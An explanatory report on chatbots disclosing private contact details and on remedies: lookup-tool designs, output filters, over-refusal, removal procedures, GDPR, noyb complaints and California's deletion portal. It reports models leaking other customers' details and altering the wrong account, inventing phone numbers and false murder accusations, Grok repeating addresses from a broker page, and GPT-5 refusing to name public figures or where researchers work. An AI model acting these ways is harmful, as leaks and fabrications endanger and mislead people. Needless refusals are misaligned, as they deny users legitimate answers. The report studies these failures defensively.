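The furniture-shop version of the spirit is dangerous because the company has connected the model to its order records. The company can limit what each lookup returns, and Zhao and colleagues measured how much this helps in a simulated online shop.

They took 87 customer-service tasks from an existing benchmark and added a second customer with the same name and postcode as the person asking for help. Thirteen models handled every task, with another model playing a customer who knew their own street address. The researchers compared four kinds of lookup:

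- **First match.** The benchmark's original tool returns the first account that fits the name and postcode.
- **Every match.** The tool returns all the accounts that fit.
- **Masked.** The tool returns all of them but hides part of each street address, as in "7** Park Avenue".
- **Street check.** The tool returns nothing until the customer gives a street address that matches an account.

A reply counted as a full leak if it showed the customer a detail that belonged only to the other person, such as an order number, e-mail address or full street address. The researchers separately counted replies that revealed only the name of the other person's street.

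| Lookup | Full leak | Other person's street named | Wrong account changed | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First match | 46.0% | 14.2% | 12.9% | 38.4% |
| Every match | 30.1% | 11.1% | 4.2% | 54.9% |
| Masked | 7.6% | 63.7% | 0.9% | 64.5% |
| Street check | 0% | 0% | 0% | 66.5% |

With no second customer, the models completed 66.0% of the tasks. The figures for the other lookups are averages over two orderings of the records, with 1,131 conversations for each ordering. The first-match lookup produced about 1,040 full leaks and the masked lookup about 170, each in 2,262 conversations. With the first-match lookup, the models leaked the other person's details in 92% of conversations when that person's record came first and in none when it came second.

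Masking the addresses prevented most full leaks but led to partial ones. To find out which account belonged to the customer, the models read out both masked addresses, which still included the street names. Hiding the street names too would protect the other person, but then the customer couldn't tell the two addresses apart.

The street check avoids this because the software compares the addresses and the model never sees the other record. When the customer was truthful, the model couldn't leak anything from that record, so the zeros in the table were certain in advance. The useful finding is that the models completed as many tasks as they did when there was no second customer.

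Better instructions can't make up for a lookup tool that hides multiple matches. Zhao and colleagues prove that if a tool returns the same result whether one record matches or two, no model can act less often when there are two until it asks the user a question. Even two of the newest models changed the wrong account in about a fifth of conversations when the lookup returned only the first match. Real tools often have a similar flaw. Of the sampled tools that limit how many records they return, about two in five gave no sign that more existed.

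All these leaks were mix-ups involving honest customers. The user talking to the spirit is deliberately asking for another person's details, and he may know his former partner's street because he used to live there, in which case he would pass a street check. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who knows the address can pass their check, and that a real shop also needs to confirm who is asking.

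The shop could go further and give the model only the logged-in customer's own orders, without phone numbers. The chatbot doesn't need a phone number to confirm a delivery date. Whatever persona it plays, the model can't disclose a number that the software never passes to it, but it can still make one up.

### Checking the reply before the user sees it

A company can also run software that checks the model's output and stops a reply containing a blocked name or anything that looks like a phone number. The best-known example seems to be a set of names that triggered errors in ChatGPT in late 2024. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported that ChatGPT gave an error message and ended the chat whenever a prompt included the name David Mayer or the name of either of two American law professors.

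The same thing happened when a user typed "David Mayer" backwards and asked ChatGPT to reverse it. The prompt didn't contain the name in its normal form, so a filter was probably checking the model's output. Because chatbots display text as they generate it, a filter like this can cut off an answer halfway through.

404 Media found no clear reason for the blocks. One of the professors had complained publicly that ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment claim against him, but he said he hadn't sued OpenAI and the company had never contacted him. OpenAI did not immediately respond to 404 Media's questions. It is unclear whether ChatGPT still blocks any names this way.

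Blocking a name stops the model from disclosing or inventing details about that person, whatever persona it is playing. But it also stops harmless discussion of their work, and it affects everyone who shares the name. Nobody could tell which David Mayer the filter was meant for. The block also drew attention to the name, prompting at least five threads on a Reddit forum for conspiracy theories. To protect most private people this way, a company would have to keep a long list of their names.

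A more selective filter could remove any phone number that appears nowhere in the conversation, the search results or the connected records. This might have protected the engineer in Spain, since an ordinary web search for his number found nothing. The filter would not have stopped Grok from repeating addresses it found on a data broker's page.

Software could check promises in a similar way. If the spirit says it is searching but the log contains no search, the software could have the model rewrite the reply. Both checks are fairly simple in principle, but there seems to be no published test of how well they work in a consumer chatbot.

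### The cost of refusing too much

Most safeguards against disclosure also block some legitimate requests, which is known as over-refusal. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) came across this in *TOOLSMITH* while testing models that search the web to answer questions about images. GPT-5 sometimes refused on privacy grounds to say who was in a photograph or where a researcher worked, even when the answer was a widely published fact about a public figure. Each refusal counted as a wrong answer.

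Sun and colleagues think GPT-5 scored below smaller models on some benchmarks partly because it refused to identify people. On three of those benchmarks, search and image tools raised Qwen3-VL-32B's average score from 32.9% to 55.5%, but raised GPT-5's only from 50.5% to 51.8%. The researchers give no refusal rate, so the size of the effect is unknown. On one of the three, which asks about things like species and landmarks, GPT-5's score fell slightly with the tools, and refusals to identify people are unlikely to explain much of that drop.

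Some of these refusals may also not have been mistakes. A model that names anyone in a photograph could help a man identify a stranger he saw on a train, and it can't always distinguish a public figure from a private person before it identifies them. Refusing to say where a named researcher works is harder to defend, since universities publish this information so that people can find their staff.

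Over-refusal affects many people because most requests are probably innocent. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 people who ask for contact details mean harm, and a safeguard refuses 90% of them and 10% of everyone else. It would refuse nine people who mean harm and 99 who don't.

That may still be worthwhile. A man who doesn't get his lost brother's number from a chatbot can ask a relative, while a woman whose former partner turns up at her new home may have to move. Refusing to give out a plumber's business number, however, protects nobody and loses the plumber a customer. A safeguard that treats private and business numbers alike will be wrong about one of them. Companies should therefore measure how often a chatbot refuses legitimate requests as well as how often it discloses contact details, because a chatbot that refuses everything would get a perfect score on disclosures alone.

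### How the spirit could answer

In the text-only app, a good reply to the man who wants his former partner's number might read:

> The spirit sets down its lantern. "I won't give you her number. I have no way to look anyone up, and it's for her to decide who has it. If you still have a friend in common, you could ask them to pass on a short message and let her decide whether to answer. If you need to reach her about a legal matter, a lawyer can do that properly. Or you can stay a while and tell me what you want to say to her."

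The lantern keeps the story going and can't mislead anyone about the real world. The spirit says it can't look anyone up, which is true of the app as well as the character. It doesn't offer to try later or hint that it knows the number but must keep it secret. A line such as "the mists forbid me to reveal it" would also refuse the request, but a user who half believes in the spirit could conclude that he can get the number by asking again or paying for another session.

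The suggestion about a friend suits someone who has lost touch. If the man mentions that she blocked him or asked him to stay away, the spirit should drop that suggestion and tell him to respect her decision, because messages passed through a friend would also be unwanted contact. If he has a legal matter to settle with her, a lawyer is still a suitable route.

If the app has a search tool, "I have no way to look anyone up" is false. The spirit should instead say that it won't search for a private person's number, and the software should not run the search in the background. In the furniture shop, the chatbot can say that it doesn't share customers' details and offer to help with the man's own order.

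If he asks the same spirit for a plumber and it can search, it should find one, give him the business's phone number and show him the page the number came from.

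## Removal requests, data brokers and privacy law

A woman whose phone number a chatbot gives out can ask the developer to suppress it or ask whoever published it to take it down, but she has no control over the model's training or the software around it. Her legal rights depend largely on where she lives.

### Asking the developer

Suppose the former partner learns that ChatGPT has been giving her number to strangers. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* explains how to ask the company to stop. She doesn't need an account to use OpenAI's privacy portal, where she chooses the request to remove personal data from ChatGPT's responses and enters the number, her reasons and an e-mail address. OpenAI also asks for proof of identity, such as a government-issued ID, and links to the chats in which the number appeared.

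The links may be hard to get, because the chats belong to other people. The engineer in Spain had a screenshot from one of his callers, but many people won't have even a screenshot. She could ask ChatGPT for her own number and send a link to that chat, but the model might not give the same answer again.

OpenAI then weighs her privacy against freedom of expression and the public interest. It considers whether she has a public role, whether the information is accurate and current, and how its appearance could affect her safety. A request to remove a private person's phone number should have a strong case, but OpenAI can refuse, and she can then complain to her privacy regulator. If OpenAI agrees, ChatGPT should stop giving out the number, but any web page that lists it will stay up.

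Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* describes two ways to object or ask for a correction: a form in Google's Help Centre and a "Report legal issue" option below each Gemini reply. The second is convenient for someone who sees the reply, but the person whose number it contains seldom does. Anthropic asks for a name, an e-mail address and details of the reply. It also accepts screenshots, which would have suited the engineer.

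These procedures cover the companies' own chatbots. Anthropic has a separate page for its commercial products, including the interface that other companies use to build on Claude. OpenAI promises only to keep the details out of ChatGPT's responses. If the spirit app runs on one of these models, the former partner may have to write to the app's owner too.

### Why the number can stay in the model

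A developer can suppress a phone number with an output filter, without changing the model's weights, but the filter has to target the right text. Blocking the engineer's name would not have helped him, because his callers had asked for a pharmacy.

Removing a phone number from the weights is much harder. Training spreads what a model learns across billions of weights that also serve other purposes, so an engineer has no single entry to delete. The surest method is to take the number out of the training text and train a new model, but that costs far too much to do for each request. Researchers are working on cheaper methods, called machine unlearning, that adjust the weights until the model stops reproducing certain text. Confirming that the text is gone is difficult because a differently worded prompt may still produce it.

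The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) concerns someone who asked OpenAI for all the personal data about them that it had used in training. OpenAI replied that it has no index of the training data by person. It can search for a specific identifier, such as an e-mail address, but this misses other mentions of the same person. It searched for the complainant's e-mail address and found nothing, then agreed to filter their verified details out of future training runs.

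That promise doesn't change models OpenAI has already trained. The complainant first wrote to OpenAI in June 2023, and the Commission didn't close the case until May 2025. It treated the complaint as settled because the complainant didn't answer its last message, so it never ruled on whether OpenAI's reply met the law's requirements.

### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, covers publicly available personal data under its text, despite a claim reported by MIT Technology Review that it does not. It defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person", with no exception for information that is already public. Article 14 also requires companies that obtain a person's data from another source to tell that person whether it came from publicly accessible sources, subject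 to some exceptions.

The GDPR's ban on processing sensitive data, such as information about health or religion, doesn't apply to data that the person has clearly made public, but a company still needs a legal basis to use it. Google cites its "legitimate interests" as the basis for processing information from publicly accessible sources, which it wouldn't need to do if the GDPR didn't apply to public information.

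Several GDPR provisions could help someone whose details a chatbot gives out. Article 5 requires companies to keep personal data accurate, and Article 16 lets people have errors corrected. Article 17 lets them have data erased in certain cases, for example when the company has no lawful reason to keep it. Article 21 lets people object when a company relies on legitimate interests to use their data, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue.

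The former partner would rely on objection and erasure, because her number is correct. The engineer could also rely on accuracy, because the statement that his number belongs to a pharmacy is false.

It is less clear how these rights apply to a model's weights. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that regulators must decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data from it or obtain such data through ordinary queries, even by accident.

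The Board's test depends on what information people can get out of a model, however the model stores it, so a model can fail even though models "do not store text like a database", as Anthropic points out. Pythia-6.9B would probably fail because it reproduced a few phone numbers from its training text.

The Board accepts that developers may train on personal data for legitimate interests if they need the data and people's rights don't outweigh those interests. It suggests letting people report memorised details so that the developer can consider making the model unlearn them. If a developer trained a model unlawfully, a regulator could fine the developer or order it to erase the training data, or even the model. The opinion guides regulators but doesn't decide any company's case.

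### The complaint for Arve Hjalmar Holmen

Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons and tried to murder the third. The accusations were false, but the answer gave his home town and the number of his sons correctly. On 20 March 2025 the Austrian privacy organisation noyb (2025) filed a complaint on his behalf with Norway's privacy regulator.

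The complaint rests on the accuracy rule in Article 5 of the GDPR. noyb argues that OpenAI, by warning users that answers may be wrong, is admitting that its model can't comply. noyb asked the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the false output and fine-tune the model. It also suggested a fine, which can reach 4% of a company's worldwide turnover.

noyb's argument from the warning goes a little too far. Article 5 requires "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data, which falls short of a guarantee. No known method ensures that a model will never invent anything about anyone. But a developer can train its model to decline when it has no source for a claim about a private person, and a regulator could well consider that a reasonable step.

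noyb also argued that Norway should decide the case because OpenAI's Irish office had no real control over the model. The Irish Data Protection Commission nevertheless became the lead authority. noyb still listed the complaint as pending on 24 November 2026, 20 months after filing it, and the latest entry in its case log dates from June 2025. An earlier complaint, noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, also passed to the Irish regulator and was still pending in December 2025.

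The Decoder reported that in that earlier case, OpenAI said it could block information about the complainant but couldn't correct individual facts. Blocking is a poor remedy for someone who wants ChatGPT to describe him accurately, but it works much better for a phone number, because the former partner wants ChatGPT to give no number at all.

Neither noyb complaint concerns a correct home address or phone number, so a ruling on accuracy might do little for the people whose addresses Grok disclosed. Regulators can get results without a ruling. The Cross-Border Data Forum reports that within weeks of regulatory pressure in 2023, OpenAI published a privacy notice and let people opt out of having their data used for training.

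### Weaker rights in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law comparable to the GDPR. California has the most protective state law, but its definition of personal information largely excludes publicly available information, including government records. The claim that MIT Technology Review reported about the GDPR is roughly true of California's law.

Residents also have few ways to enforce the rights they do have. If a data broker ignores a request, they can complain to CalPrivacy, the state's privacy regulator, but they generally can't sue unless there has been a data breach.

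Defamation law offers little help. *A man filed a complaint against OpenAI saying ChatGPT falsely accused him* (Smith, 2025) cites an American lawyer who said Holmen would struggle to win a defamation claim, partly because ChatGPT had made the accusation only to him. The engineer's callers did see the false statement about his number, but being mistaken for a pharmacy hardly damages anyone's reputation. If a chatbot discloses someone's correct address, that person has no defamation claim because the statement is true.

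### California's deletion portal

California's Delete Act of 2023 led to the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), which opened on 1 January 2026. A resident can use it to tell every registered data broker to delete their information. CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026) describes the process:

1. The resident proves that they live in California and enters details such as their name, phone number and e-mail address.
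2. The portal hashes these details, which means that it turns each one into a scrambled string of characters. The same phone number always produces the same string.
3. Each broker downloads the strings, hashes its own records in the same way and looks for matches.
4. If it finds one, it must delete everything it holds on that person, apart from exempt information, and repeat this every 45 days in case it collects the data again.

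If a broker's records list the former partner only under an old number, the broker may find no match when she enters just her new one. If the details match several people, the broker can keep the records but must stop selling them.

Brokers had to start processing requests on 1 August 2026. By early October, more than 550,000 people had signed up, according to CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026). Of these, 99% had information deleted by at least one broker, and 70% by 100 or more. One hundred is about 15% of the more than 650 registered brokers, though many brokers will have held nothing on a given person. The figures don't show how many people's addresses disappeared from people-search sites, which matters most for doxxing.

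*Privacy Without Remedy* (Gueorguieva, King and colleagues, 2026) examined how 250 registered brokers handled privacy requests before DROP deletions began. Faults such as broken links made it impossible to exercise every right the law grants at 43% of the brokers, and 64% made requests needlessly laborious. DROP avoids the brokers' own request forms, but it still relies on brokers to delete the records and report truthfully. Their past conduct gives some reason for doubt, and independent audits don't begin until 2028.

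A broker may have to pay a penalty of $200 a day for each deletion request it fails to process, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *DROP Is Now Live*. Ignoring 1,000 requests for 30 days could therefore cost $6 million.

### Brokers that supply AI developers

California also requires brokers to declare whether they shared people's data with, or sold it to, a developer of generative AI in the past year. The answers appear in CalPrivacy's *California Data Broker Registry*. According to Stanford HAI's *Regulating Data Brokers in the Age of AI* (2026), the registry's 2026 edition shows 32 brokers selling data to such developers.

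Data brokers report their own sales to generative AI developers, and CalPrivacy warned in *Enforcement Advisory Targets Incorrect Information in Data Broker Registration* (2026) that some had filed incorrect information. A declared sale doesn't mean that anyone's address entered a model's training text. For example, Google develops generative AI and also sells advertising, so a broker that supplied it with marketing data would presumably have to report it. Stanford HAI notes that little is known about how developers use the data they buy.

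Anthropic's *Model training notice* lists purchased datasets, including non-public ones from businesses, among the sources of training data, but this doesn't show that any came from a data broker or contained contact details.

A chatbot with web search can repeat a data broker's page even if its developer bought no data, as Grok apparently did in Futurism's test. The 32 brokers are therefore probably a poor guide to which brokers expose people through chatbots.

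### Deleting details at the source

Sherman, a scholar in residence at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American non-profit, blames data brokers for selling people's addresses. He sees them as the source, which is a good argument for sending them removal requests first. If a broker takes down the former partner's page, neither a chatbot nor a stalker using an ordinary search engine can find her number there, whereas a successful request to OpenAI affects only ChatGPT.

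The large American developers argue for a right to collect anything publicly available, because they train their models on it. Sherman sees this as a third way developers contribute to doxxing, besides giving out addresses and directing users to brokers, because the same freedom lets brokers copy public records and sell them. Sherman hopes developers will improve their chatbots' answers but doubts they will give up this position.

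Deleting a broker's page doesn't change a model that has already been trained on it. For most private people, though, a page that any search can still find is probably a greater risk, since models in Makhlouf and colleagues' tests rarely reproduced details that appeared only a few times in the training text.

Public records are a more serious limit because brokers may keep information that comes from them. Even a registered broker can leave an address online after a DROP request if it copied the address from a government register. California's regulator took action against Background Alert, a company whose product focused on public records, for failing to register. According to *California Privacy Protection Agency Ramps Up Data Broker Oversight* (2025), the company agreed to stop operating as a data broker for three years instead of paying a $50,000 fine. Other brokers can still sell the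 same records.

Protecting those addresses means changing what the government publishes. California's Safe at Home programme gives some people at particular risk, including victims of stalking, a substitute address to use in public records. The programme can't retrieve copies that brokers made before the person joined.

A number that a model made up has no source to delete. If the models made up the engineer's number, only their developers can stop them from giving it out.
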